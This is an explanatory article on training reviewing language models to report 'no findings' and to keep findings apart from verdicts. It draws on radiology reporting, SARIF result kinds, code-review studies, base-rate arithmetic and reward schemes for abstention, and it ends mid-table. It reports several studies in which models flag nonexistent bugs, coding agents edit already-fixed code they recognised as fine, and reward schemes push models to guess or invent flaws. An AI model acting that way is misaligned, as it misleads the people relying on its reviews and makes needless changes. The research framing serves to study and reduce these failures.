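# Training language models to report "no findings" and to keep findings separate from verdicts

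## What is a report of no findings, and how does a finding differ from a verdict?

People ask language models what is wrong or notable in code, mathematical proofs, medical reports, datasets and other models. A language model used this way is a reviewing model. Reviewing models often report problems that do not exist, and they often go from observing a pattern to making a judgment that belonged to the person who asked. Both habits make their answers hard to use. Training against either one requires distinguishing several kinds of answer that look very similar.

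Suppose a programmer gives a model one short function and asks whether anything is wrong with it. The model could answer "line 14 divides by a value that may be zero", "this code must be rejected", "I found nothing", "I cannot tell without the caller" (the code that runs the function and supplies its inputs), or "this code is safe".

The remark about line 14 is a finding, meaning a descriptive claim that a stated pattern is present at a stated place, with evidence for it. Here the evidence would be that the divisor is an input and that nothing above line 14 rules out zero. The programmer can open the file and check this in a minute. "This code must be rejected" is a verdict, a judgment on the whole that settles or recommends what to do. Checking it takes knowledge from outside the function, such as whether every caller already screens out zeros, whether the code runs a payroll or a temporary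 demo, and how much risk the team accepts. The finding can therefore be true even if the verdict is wrong. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can describe a pattern without judging it at all, but the difference between these two answers is clear enough for practical purposes.

In a null report, such as "I found nothing," the model claims that it searched and found nothing. In an abstention, such as "I cannot tell without the caller," the model declines to answer because it lacks something it needs. After the abstention, the programmer fetches the caller and asks again, but after the null report she has nothing to fetch.

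"This code is safe" is a verdict, although, like a report of no findings, it mentions no problem. It covers every input and every type of fault, including faults that the model never looked for. A model that has searched for arithmetic errors and found none can justifiably say only "I found nothing", and the value of that report depends on how good the search was.

### Findings and impressions in radiology

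Radiology reports already separate findings from conclusions. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, first issued in 1991 and last revised in 2025, suggests a format in which the findings section describes what the images show, in anatomical and pathological terms. A separate "impression" section gives a specific diagnosis where possible, or a list of candidate diagnoses where not, along with any follow-up the radiologist suggests. The format also has a place for limitations, such as anything that may have made the examination less sensitive or less specific. If something prevents the radiologist from answering the clinical question, the radiologist should state what it is, which makes the abstention explicit.

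According to the *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology*, almost all radiology reports have separate sections for the findings and the conclusion. Breast imaging also has an explicit rule for getting from one to the other. As *How to improve your breast cancer program* explains, the radiologist lists the findings in a standard vocabulary, then gives a degree of suspicion and a recommendation in the conclusion, called the impression. The most suspicious feature determines the final category, so a doctor who doubts the category can see which observation produced it.

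Radiologists treat absences a little differently from programmers. *Radiology reporting in rectal cancer using magnetic resonance imaging* defines findings as descriptions of positive or negative observations, so "no enlarged lymph nodes" is itself a finding. This splits one large null report into many small ones. A 2026 template for cancer imaging, *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, goes through each organ system and uses "unremarkable" or "normal" wherever the radiologist sees nothing relevant. A reader can then tell which organs the radiologist examined, which a bare "nothing found" would not show. However, only three of the six national and international guidelines that *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compared recommended reporting normal findings.

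Doctors who receive radiology reports seem to want both findings and a verdict. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 77.8% of about 145 clinicians wanted the report to cover each organ system whether normal or not, and 91.7% wanted a final comment in addition to the findings. Most wanted that comment to contain a diagnosis. The survey covers only one hospital, but it suggests that clinicians want more than findings alone. Putting the comment in its own section lets them see which part is the verdict.

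But the content of a remark, not its heading, decides whether it is a finding or a verdict. The American College of Radiology warns that interpretations "may appear anywhere in a radiology report", including the findings section. The warning comes from a passage that reserves interpretation for physicians, though a technologist who acquired the images may pass on draft observations from the session. By the same test, a reviewing model that writes "dangerous, do not merge" under the heading "Findings" has given a verdict.

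### Result kinds in code analysis

Programmers have a similar convention. Static analysers are ordinary programs that check code without running it, and many write their results in a shared file format called SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format), which the standards body OASIS maintains. Each result concerns one rule, such as "never divide by a value that may be zero", and has one of six "kinds".

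| Kind | Meaning | Nearest answer about the function |
|---|---|---|
| fail | The result represents a problem; a separate field gives its severity | "Line 14 divides by a value that may be zero" |
| pass | The tool evaluated the rule and found no problem | "I found nothing" |
| open | The tool evaluated the rule but had too little information to decide | "I cannot tell without the caller" |
| review | A person must look and decide whether there is a problem | None |
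| informational | The tool reports a fact that indicates no problem, such as the compiler version | None |
| notApplicable | The tool did not evaluate the rule, because it does not apply to this item | None |

No result kind means "this code must be rejected" or "this code is safe". Each result applies only to its rule, and people decide about the program as a whole. A pass is therefore a null report with a stated scope, and "notApplicable" distinguishes a rule the tool never checked from one it checked and found satisfied. OASIS also requires support that makes a finding checkable. Where the information is available and relevant, each result's message must identify the location, the condition that triggered the report, the risks of not fixing it, and the circumstances in which the user may dismiss it as a false positive.

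In a February 2019 exchange on the mailing list of the committee that wrote the format, OASIS's *Change draft for #317* (2019), one member wrote that she still had a hard time telling "open" from "review". Larry Golding, who had drafted the change, replied that "open" is for tools that attempt proofs. Such a tool may prove a violation, prove there is none, or detect no violation but be unable to rule one out, and "open" covers the last case. "Review" is for rules that the tool cannot check. David Keaton added that after "open" the user supplies more assertions (statements of what the code may assume) so that the tool can finish its proof, whereas after "review" a person reads the code.

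Under Golding's explanation, a language model's null report falls somewhere between "pass" and "open". It fits the definition of "pass", which requires only that the tool evaluated the rule and found no problem. But for a tool that attempts proofs, "pass" means it has proved that no violation exists, and finding nothing without a proof counts as "open". A model that has read a function and noticed nothing wrong has usually proved nothing, so filing its report under "pass" does not provide the guarantee that a proof would.

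The distinctions are also lost unless the software that receives the report reads them. In SARIF, a result without a "kind" counts as a fail. GitHub accepts SARIF files and uses each result to fill in the details of one alert, but the list of result properties in GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* does not include "kind". A tool that records its passes may therefore produce alerts about code in which it found no problems.

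### The same split in AI code review

Current formats for models that review work separate findings from verdicts, but some do not let the model abstain from a verdict. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* explains how to run the company's coding agent, Codex, on every proposed change to a codebase. The model returns a list of findings, which may be empty. Each finding has a title, an explanation, a confidence score, a file and a range of lines. The model must also return an overall verdict, which in the GitHub version of the recipe can only be "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". A model that cannot tell which applies has to choose one and attach a low confidence score.

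When the list of findings is empty, the recipe's script posts no line comments but still posts the verdict. A report of no findings will therefore probably reach the programmer as "patch is correct", which is a stronger claim than finding no problems. If an error leaves the output file missing, the script posts no comments at all, so a programmer who sees no line comments needs the verdict to know whether a review took place.

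GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, gives a verdict on every change it reviews, but people decide in advance whether that verdict can count toward accepting the change. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review since September 2026 has included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, alongside the detailed comments. The assessment does not count toward the approvals that a project requires before it accepts a change. By default, Copilot cannot submit an approval that does count, but administrators can allow it to do so across an organization, in one repository or only for chosen file paths.

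### Precision, recall and the base rate

A false alarm is a report of a problem that does not exist. False alarms matter more when real problems are rare.

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 items, of which 50 have a flaw, and reports at most one finding per item. The base rate, the share of inspected items that contain a problem, is 5%. The model's recall, the share of real problems that it reports, is 90%, so it catches 45 of the 50 flaws. It also raises a false alarm on 20% of the 950 clean items, which adds 190 false findings. The programmer receives 235 findings, of which 45 are real, so the precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is 19%.

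In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

The two rates have different denominators. The 20% is the share of clean items that the model flags, and the 81% is the share of findings that are wrong. If half of the 1,000 items had flaws, the same model would produce 450 real findings and 100 false ones, for a precision of 82%. If only ten had flaws, precision would fall to about 4%. The model is equally skilled in all three cases. Precision measured on a test set with many bugs is therefore a poor guide to precision on a codebase with few.

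Better recall hardly improves precision. If the model in the example caught all 50 flaws, its precision would rise only to 21%. To make half its findings real at the original 90% recall, it would have to cut false alarms from 20% of clean items to just under 5%, which means correctly reporting no findings on just over 95% of clean items instead of 80%.

A model that returned a null report for every item would be right about 950 of the 1,000, against 805 for the model in the example (45 flaws caught and 760 clean items left alone), but it would be useless because its recall would be zero. Developers have to trade false alarms against missed flaws, and instructions alone can shift the balance. OpenAI did this in its code reviewers with guidelines that ranged from reporting only the most serious and certain faults to reporting everything the model could find. Precision and recall can also improve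 together. The company's GPT-5.1-Codex beat the earlier GPT-5 on both when it had access to the whole repository and special supporting software.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reward

Unlike instructions, training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how probable each possible continuation of a text is.

Fine-tuning trains a model further, on chosen examples, after it has learned from a very large body of text. To fine-tune a model to review code, a developer might collect several thousand functions and pair each with a good engineer's review. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make those reviews more probable. The model learns whatever the examples have in common, whether or not the developer meant to teach it. If every review lists a fault, the model will tend to list one too.

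In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reviews, often several for the same function, instead of copying an example answer. Each review receives a score. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring reviews more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so over many rounds the model drifts toward whatever scores well.

That score is the reward, a number that can come from a person, another model or a program, such as one that runs the function with a zero to see whether it crashes. The developer chooses what the reward measures. If it gives one point for each real flaw and deducts nothing for mistakes, the model with 45 real findings and 190 false ones would score 45, the same as if it had raised no false alarms.

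## Why do models report problems that are not there?

How often a model objects to correct code depends a good deal on what else the request asks for. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this on over 700 short programming tasks. Each task had a description of what the program should do, one correct program and one buggy program. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two public sets of small Python exercises, and QuixBugs, a small public collection of algorithms with known defects. Five models judged every program without running it: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

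Every model worked under three prompts. The shortest asked whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second asked for a yes or no and then a brief explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. Answering "no" to a correct program is a false alarm. (Jin and Chen count "correct" as the positive result, so they call this error a false negative.)

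On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs under the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it also had to explain itself, and 73.2% when it also had to supply a fix. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% under the shortest prompt to zero under the longest. With the longest prompt, it caught four more buggy programs than with the shortest but rejected 77 more correct ones. On MBPP, it caught at most 19 more buggy programs and rejected 267 more correct ones. If 5% of programs were faulty, about one in six rejections would be correct under the shortest prompt at the HumanEval rates, and about one in fifteen under the longest.

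The model can be pictured as scoring how likely each program is to be wrong and answering "no" when the score passes a threshold. A model that got better at telling good code from bad would catch more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold alone would increase both the bugs caught and the false alarms. This happened with GPT-4o, and because it was already catching almost every bug, nearly all of its additional "no" answers were for correct programs.

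Jin and Chen suggest that longer prompts make models audit the code more deeply. This is doubtful, at least for GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage before it replies. It had to write "yes" or "no" before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused any rejections. GPT-4o may have treated the request for a fix as a sign that something needed fixing. It may also matter that the longest prompt gave the model more to do only if it answered "no".

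The other models' results changed less, or less steadily. The table shows false alarms on HumanEval. It includes two runs of the longest prompt because Jin and Chen used a second run as the baseline for a later experiment.

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Second run of the longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
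| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| Mistral Small | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

The longer prompt clearly raises false alarms for GPT-4o and Llama. It probably does for Claude too, but these figures don't show by how much, because Claude's two runs of the same prompt differ by ten points, which is as large as the effect in the first run. Gemini's rise disappears in the second run. The extra requests cannot be the whole explanation, because every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs even when the prompt asked only for a yes or no (first column).

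### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false alarms by the main reason the model gave. In 48.2%, the model reported faulty logic or a missing step in the program, often without a testable example. In 14.1%, it rejected the program for breaking a requirement that was not in the task. Another 13.2% were mistaken claims about boundaries, such as that a correct "<" should have been "≤", and in 11.7% the model had misread the task. Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare.

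Some of these objections take much more work to dismiss than others. A programmer can settle a claim about a boundary by running the program on the boundary value, but she has no specific test to run for "The algorithm does not handle all cases correctly." That objection hardly counts as a finding, because it doesn't identify a pattern at any particular place.

When a model proposes a fix, a programmer can run it to check the model's complaint. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. It runs the original program and the model's corrected version on the same tests, and overturns the model's rejection of the original if the two behave alike or the correction breaks something. Averaged over the five models, false alarms on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the share of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted rose from zero to 1.8%. This result is less impressive than it looks because the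 filter uses the same tests that the benchmark uses to decide whether a program is correct, and a programmer who already had such tests would have little need for the model's opinion.

Even a correct rejection can come with a wrong reason. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation described the symptom correctly 98.2% of the time but named the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time. GPT-4o also graded the explanations and may have been too strict. In one example from Jin and Chen, a digit-counting loop stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. GPT-4o identified that condition, but its explanation was graded as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the official label was a wrong value.

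### Whether the "correct" programs were correct

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The task descriptions are short, and the reference program sometimes follows only one of several sensible readings. A model's fair objection based on another reading would then count as a false alarm.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives some idea of how often models report problems that are not there. Dong tested CrossAudit, a system in which a model from one company audits work by a model from another, on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with stricter hidden tests. He took 20 programs that the auditor had flagged even though they passed every test, and compared their outputs with those of the benchmark's reference solution on the inputs mentioned in the findings. Two programs disagreed with the reference. Nine agreed on every input, so the auditor's own examples did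 not support its objection. The findings on the other nine contained no usable input, so this check could neither confirm nor refute them.

In a separate experiment on reports of scientific results, Dong's auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that he had built to be free of faults. When he read the flags, he found that eight were correct, because he had made mistakes in building the reports. A measured false-alarm rate can therefore include the experimenter's errors as well as the model's.

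Ambiguity does not explain everything. GPT-4o saw the same descriptions and programs under all three prompts, but its rejection rate rose from 26% to 73%. Vague descriptions might account for much of the 26%, but not for the increase. At most, as Jin and Chen concede, a longer prompt may suggest stricter standards of review, which would be another way for the prompt to change the model's threshold for rejecting a program.

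Other false alarms are plain factual errors. Dong also gave two models 140 clean data tables, each with a description of its columns. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged four. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, flagged 67, and for at least 48 of those it made a plainly false claim about the file, such as giving the wrong number of rows or saying a column was missing when it was there.

### False alarms in newer models

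GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are well behind the models that programmers use in late 2026, and newer models might no longer report problems that are not there. *VIBEPASS* (2026), a benchmark by Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, seems as if it should settle the question. It asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether programs for hard competition problems were correct. Mean accuracy was 71.4%, and GPT-5.2-Codex did best with 85.0%.

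But each of the 173 test cases contains a buggy program, and every accuracy is a multiple of 1/173, so the score appears to count only the bugs that models caught. A model that called every program buggy would have scored 100%. The benchmark measures recall, so its results don't show how often models raise false alarms.

The benchmark does show how often a correct "buggy" verdict came with a real finding. After judging a program buggy, the model had to produce a test that the program would fail, consisting of an input and the correct output. On average, the models managed this for only about two thirds of the bugs they had correctly recognised. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 60%. In another condition, Bansal and colleagues told the models that each program had a bug. The models then produced a working test for about a third of the programs they had earlier judged correct.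 Phrasing requests as though a bug must exist turns up real bugs, so it is understandable that people do it. The benchmark cannot show how the models would have responded if they had been told the same about correct programs.

Dong's figures do cover correct programs. GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times and marked 16.0% of the correct ones as needing to be blocked in at least one reading. GPT-6 Astra, with four readings, did so for 10.7%. These rates are much lower than Jin and Chen's, but Dong's auditors also saw some of the tests, and he counted only objections the model graded serious enough to block the work. Counting only those objections lowers the rate considerably for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 3.3% of correct programs over eight readings but reported some finding, serious or not, on 34.0%.

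The low rates also came with many missed bugs. Terra's eight readings caught 30.0% of the faulty programs and Astra's four caught 32.7%, although these were hard cases that had already passed the visible tests.

Security reviews seem to produce more false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports rates between 15% and 46% for leading general-purpose models looking for vulnerabilities in single functions, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of all samples. The paper argues for specialised security models and reports a rate of 9.7% for its own, so its comparison deserves some caution.

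### How the wording moves newer models

The wording of the request still affects how often newer models report problems. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. One prompt told the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and another told it to identify potential violations. The second wording raised GPT 5.2's false-alarm rate by 13.8 percentage points and its recall by 11.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 23.4 and 16.9 points. Precision hardly changed, as one would expect if the models flagged code more readily but were no better at recognising vulnerabilities.

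Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance and looking for violations are arguably different tasks, so they also tested two prompts that gave the same instruction but opened with different sentences. In one, the models were told that recognising safe code prevents needless delays, and in the other, that missing a vulnerability could lead to a serious breach. GPT 5.2's false alarm rate differed by 21.7 points between the two. On average, the eight models caught about as many vulnerabilities with the warning as with a neutral request, but their detection rate was some 25 points lower with the reassurance. So even without any mention of the stakes, the models searched much as if they had been warned of a breach.

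Dong got a similar result by adding one sentence to his auditor's rulebook, which told the auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover. Recall rose by 30.9 points and false alarms by 20.7.

Sometimes the wording of a task changes what a model checks for, as well as how readily it flags a problem. When Dong's auditor reviewed scientific code, the task text at first described a whole research problem, although the program was meant to carry out only one step of it. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 68.7% of correct programs. Some of its objections were accurate given that text, because the programs did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the text to name the single step, the share of correct programs flagged fell to 36.0%, and recall fell from 87.7% to 72.8%.

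Models show the same sensitivity when asked to repair code. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands on their own) 200 real reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but they edited it in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged 60.5% of the time. An explicit instruction to edit the code lowered the rate to 36.5%. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first and then fix it also lowered the rate, to 47.5%. The rate rose to 88.5% when the agent was also told that, if the bug no longer occurred, it should report this and change nothing. More thinking time made no significant difference.

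The effect of that last instruction is clearest in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model recognised about equally often that the bug was already fixed, in 81.0% of cases when the prompt mentioned the option of changing nothing and 79.5% when it did not. But it left the code alone in 80.5% of cases with the option and only 65.5% without it. When the prompt didn't present a null report as an acceptable way to finish, the model often edited the code even though it had recognised that there was nothing to fix.

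This instruction also made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to wrongly leave code unchanged when an earlier fix was incomplete. It did so in 93.6% of such cases, up from 77.3% without the instruction.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) suggests that more recent models have the same habit. When asked to review five sound code changes and fix any problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each altered the code in all 25 of their runs. Five changes is a small sample, the agents could not run the tests, and Wynter's company sells a checking tool that the study evaluates. An unnecessary edit also differs slightly from a false finding, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour shows, but it makes about as much extra work for the reviewer.

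### Why "possibly" does not help

Admitting doubt seems to do very little to make a model's false alarms less harmful. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company ran security-focused models on its own code. One was Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it had been invited to test. Cloudflare found that models asked for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. The models hedge these reports with words like "possibly" and "potentially", and the hedged findings far outnumber the solid ones. Cloudflare gives no counts, and some of the hedged findings arose because it had deliberately set up its system to over-report.

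Hedging makes a finding more honest but no quicker to check. Suppose a model sends a programmer 200 findings, 20 of them real, and each takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all takes 50 hours, even if every one is marked "possibly", because she can't tell from that word which ones to skip. Hedging would save time only if the model used it selectively, so that she could learn that plain findings are usually right and hedged ones usually wrong, and check the hedged ones last.

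Hedging can even make a finding slower to check. A reviewer can test "line 14 divides by zero when the list is empty" with one run, but to dismiss "line 14 could in theory divide by zero", she has to confirm that no caller can supply a zero. Cloudflare found Mythos Preview easier to work with largely because it hedged less and more often supplied a working demonstration that the bug was real.

### What training may contribute

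The experiments show that the request changes how readily a model reports a problem, but not why models lean toward reporting in the first place. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning, because coding models practise mostly on tasks that require a change and so rarely or never earn a reward for leaving code as it is. Jin and Chen guess that, because boundary errors are common in real code, a model may treat their frequency as evidence that the program it is reviewing has one. Other possible causes are scoring that rewards guessing, training in which a critic can earn rewards for bugs it invents, and training that tunes a reviewer to over-report.

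Part of the behaviour may be a reasonable response to the request itself. People seldom report bugs that do not exist or ask for a corrected version of a program they believe is fine, so a sensible human reviewer would also become more suspicious on reading such a request. If faults really are more likely when people make such requests, a lower threshold for reporting them is appropriate. But it leads to false reports when someone sends the same request about every file in a codebase and most of the files are sound.

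That explanation cannot account for the agents that established that a bug was gone and edited the code anyway. They had better evidence than the request and did not act on it, which fits the suspicion about reinforcement learning fairly well. Confirming that suspicion would require comparing two models that differ only in how many of their training tasks had nothing wrong with them. Gloaguen and colleagues, like Jin and Chen, compared already trained models, which differ in size, data and much else.

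## How can training reward a correct report of nothing?

If coding models are rarely rewarded for leaving sound code alone, the natural remedy is to reward them for it. The right size for that reward, and for the penalty for wrongly reporting no findings, is less obvious. Most of the relevant research is about a related problem: how to train a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses a date and no chance if it abstains. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial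 credit. The same four researchers published another paper on the subject, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

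Training on right-or-wrong scores probably has a similar effect. Extra training in reasoning usually rewards only correct final answers, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a comparison in which models with this training were 24% worse at abstaining, on average, than their counterparts without it.

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can then expect

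p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain.

Under this rule, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −56 per hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −201. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, higher than both, which suggests that training with such penalties could teach a model to abstain too often.

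### Payoffs for a null report

A developer cannot simply substitute "I found nothing" for "I don't know". An abstention makes no claim about the item, whereas a null report is wrong whenever the item has a flaw. If every null report earned 0, missing a flaw would carry no penalty, and correctly passing a clean item would earn no more than declining to judge it. The reward for a null report therefore has to depend on whether the item is clean. The table shows one such scheme, which deducts 3 points for either kind of mistake.

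| | Finding | Null report | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed item | +1 if the reported flaw is real, −3 if not | −3 | 0 |
| Clean item | −3 | +1 | 0 |

Let p now be the probability that the item has a flaw, and assume for simplicity that the model would name the right flaw if there were one. A finding then earns 4p − 3 points on average, and a null report earns 1 − 4p. The model scores best by reporting a finding when p is above 75%, giving a null report when p is below 25%, and abstaining in between. If missed flaws are worse than false alarms, the developer might deduct 9 points for a mistaken null report. The model should then give a null report only when p is below 10%.

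A model can have good evidence that something is wrong without being able to say what. If it is 90% sure of a flaw but only 40% sure that it has identified the right one, a finding scores an average of −1.4 points and a null report −2.6, so it should abstain. This situation is common, as Bansal and colleagues found when models recognised bugs they could not demonstrate. A review that lists several issues also needs a reward for the accuracy of each one, which this table does not provide.

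### When the reward cannot check a null report

To use these payoffs, the developer has to know which training items are clean. For ordinary code, often nobody knows. A failing test proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass every test and still have bugs.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what a model learns when only one of its two possible answers can be checked. Their models judged short Python functions, half of them correct and half with a single planted bug. The answer "correct" always earned b points. The answer "buggy" earned r points if the model supplied an input on which the function failed, and nothing otherwise. If the model finds such an input for a buggy function with probability p, reporting the bug earns more on average than answering "correct" only when p × r is greater than b.

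One of their models, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion weights, supplied a working input in 73.5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning, so by this reasoning r has to be at least 1.36 times b. Giving one point for either answer should teach such a model to call buggy programs correct. A model can avoid this if its success rate rises fast enough during training, though in the experiments this happened only when the rewards were already close to break-even.

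Giving a far larger reward for finding bugs also backfires. When p × r was twice b, both code models recognised correct programs about as often after 100 training steps as before. When it was three times b, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. The reward for real bugs had made them more likely to answer "buggy" on all programs, even though that answer was never rewarded on a correct one.

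The influence also runs the other way, since each reward for calling a correct program correct makes the model slightly more likely to call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers all receive the same reward, so correct programs stop having this effect once the model calls nearly all of them correct, but the effect is strong until then. In runs with payoffs just above break-even, the code models almost stopped reporting bugs at first and recovered later. A developer who looked at such a run early might conclude that the reward had failed.

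Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for proven flaws and lowering it once the model gets better at proving them. They tested this on logic puzzles in which a model must say whether a conclusion follows from given rules. When the reward was lowered to slightly below break-even, models gave the right verdict on at least 67% of the puzzles where the conclusion did not follow. Models trained with that lower reward from the start did so on at most 47%.

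A developer can avoid the problem by training on items already known to be flawed or sound. Bottman and Oblomkov made each buggy program by changing one detail of a correct one, for example replacing "n − 1" with "n − 2". They had hidden tests that distinguished the two versions, but left them out of the reward to imitate bugs that tests miss. A developer training a reviewer for actual use would include those tests in the reward and penalize every null report on a program with a planted bug.

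### How many clean items to include

A model trained only on flawed items never loses points for assuming there is a flaw. Adding clean items makes that assumption sometimes wrong, and their share of the training set affects how the model should interpret ambiguous evidence.

Suppose a pattern, such as division without a check for zero, is nine times as likely to appear in a flawed function as in a clean one. If half of all functions are flawed, the odds of a flaw start at 1 to 1 and rise to 9 to 1 when the model sees the pattern, which is a 90% chance. If 2% are flawed, the odds rise from 2 to 98 to 18 to 98, which is a chance of about 16%. With the payoffs in the table, the model should report a finding in the first case and give a null report in the second. If a model learned from the first set of functions and applied the same habit to a codebase where 2% are flawed, it would report the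 pattern every time and lose an average of about 2.4 points per report.

If the training set had the same proportion of flawed functions as the codebase, only 20 in 1,000 would have a flaw for the model to learn from. A model that gave a null report on all 1,000 would earn 0.92 points per function out of 1, so it would gain little by learning to find flaws.

Another option is to train on a balanced set, so that the model sees plenty of flaws, and then require stronger evidence before it reports a flaw in actual use. If 2% of functions in use are flawed, evidence must be 147 times more likely on flawed functions than on clean ones to make a flaw 75% likely. In the balanced set, the same evidence would make a flaw 99.3% likely. This threshold is easy to calculate, but it works only if the model can distinguish a 99.3% chance from, say, a 97% chance, and few models are likely to be that well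 calibrated.

### Matched pairs in radiology

A study of proofreading in radiology shows what balanced training can achieve. The Radiological Society of North America's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes how Yifan Peng of Weill Cornell Medicine and his colleagues trained models to spot errors in chest X-ray reports. They had GPT-4 write 828 pairs of reports, each with one error-free report and one containing errors. The errors were missing or misplaced uses of "no", confusions of left and right, wrong statements about change since an earlier scan, and transcription mistakes.

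RSNA's *Fine-tuned LLMs Boost Error Detection in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes how researchers also took 307 real, error-free reports from a public database and had GPT-4 write a faulty version of each. Half of the 2,270 reports in the full dataset were clean. About 80% were used for training and the rest for testing.

Pairing keeps a model from succeeding through irrelevant cues. If all the faulty reports concerned pneumonia and all the clean ones fractures, a model could learn to flag pneumonia. The 828 synthetic pairs guard against such cues fairly well because GPT-4 wrote both reports in each pair. The other 307 pairs guard against them less well. GPT-4 wrote only the faulty reports in those pairs and the clean ones were real, so a model might have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing.

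The researchers measured performance by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.538 before fine-tuning and 0.780 after it. GPT-4 scored 0.683 without fine-tuning. Putting one or four worked examples in the prompt did not improve the fine-tuned model's overall score. Fine-tuning on this set helped, but measuring how much of the gain came from the clean reports would require a second model trained on the faulty reports alone.

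The researchers then ran the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real hospital reports and kept only the errors that both models flagged. This left 606 reports, about 1.1% of the total, even though half of the training reports contained errors. Two radiologists checked 200 of the 606. Both confirmed the error in 99 cases, and at least one did in 163.

Precision was between 50% and 82%, depending on whose judgment is used. If the 200 reports were typical, the two models together raised false alarms on only 0.2% to 0.6% of reports. By the stricter standard, half of the flags were still wrong, because real errors of these types are rare. The radiologists reviewed only flagged reports, so it is unknown how many errors the models missed. RSNA also notes that synthetic errors may not capture the complexity of real ones.

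### Rewards with three values

In reinforcement learning, the simplest way to distinguish an abstention from an error is to give them different rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Suppose a model answers a hard question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know". If both answers earn −1, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If the abstention earns 0, it scores above the average of the pair and becomes more likely.

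They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let it consult retrieved documents. They also tried a right-or-wrong reward and two other rewards for abstaining.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
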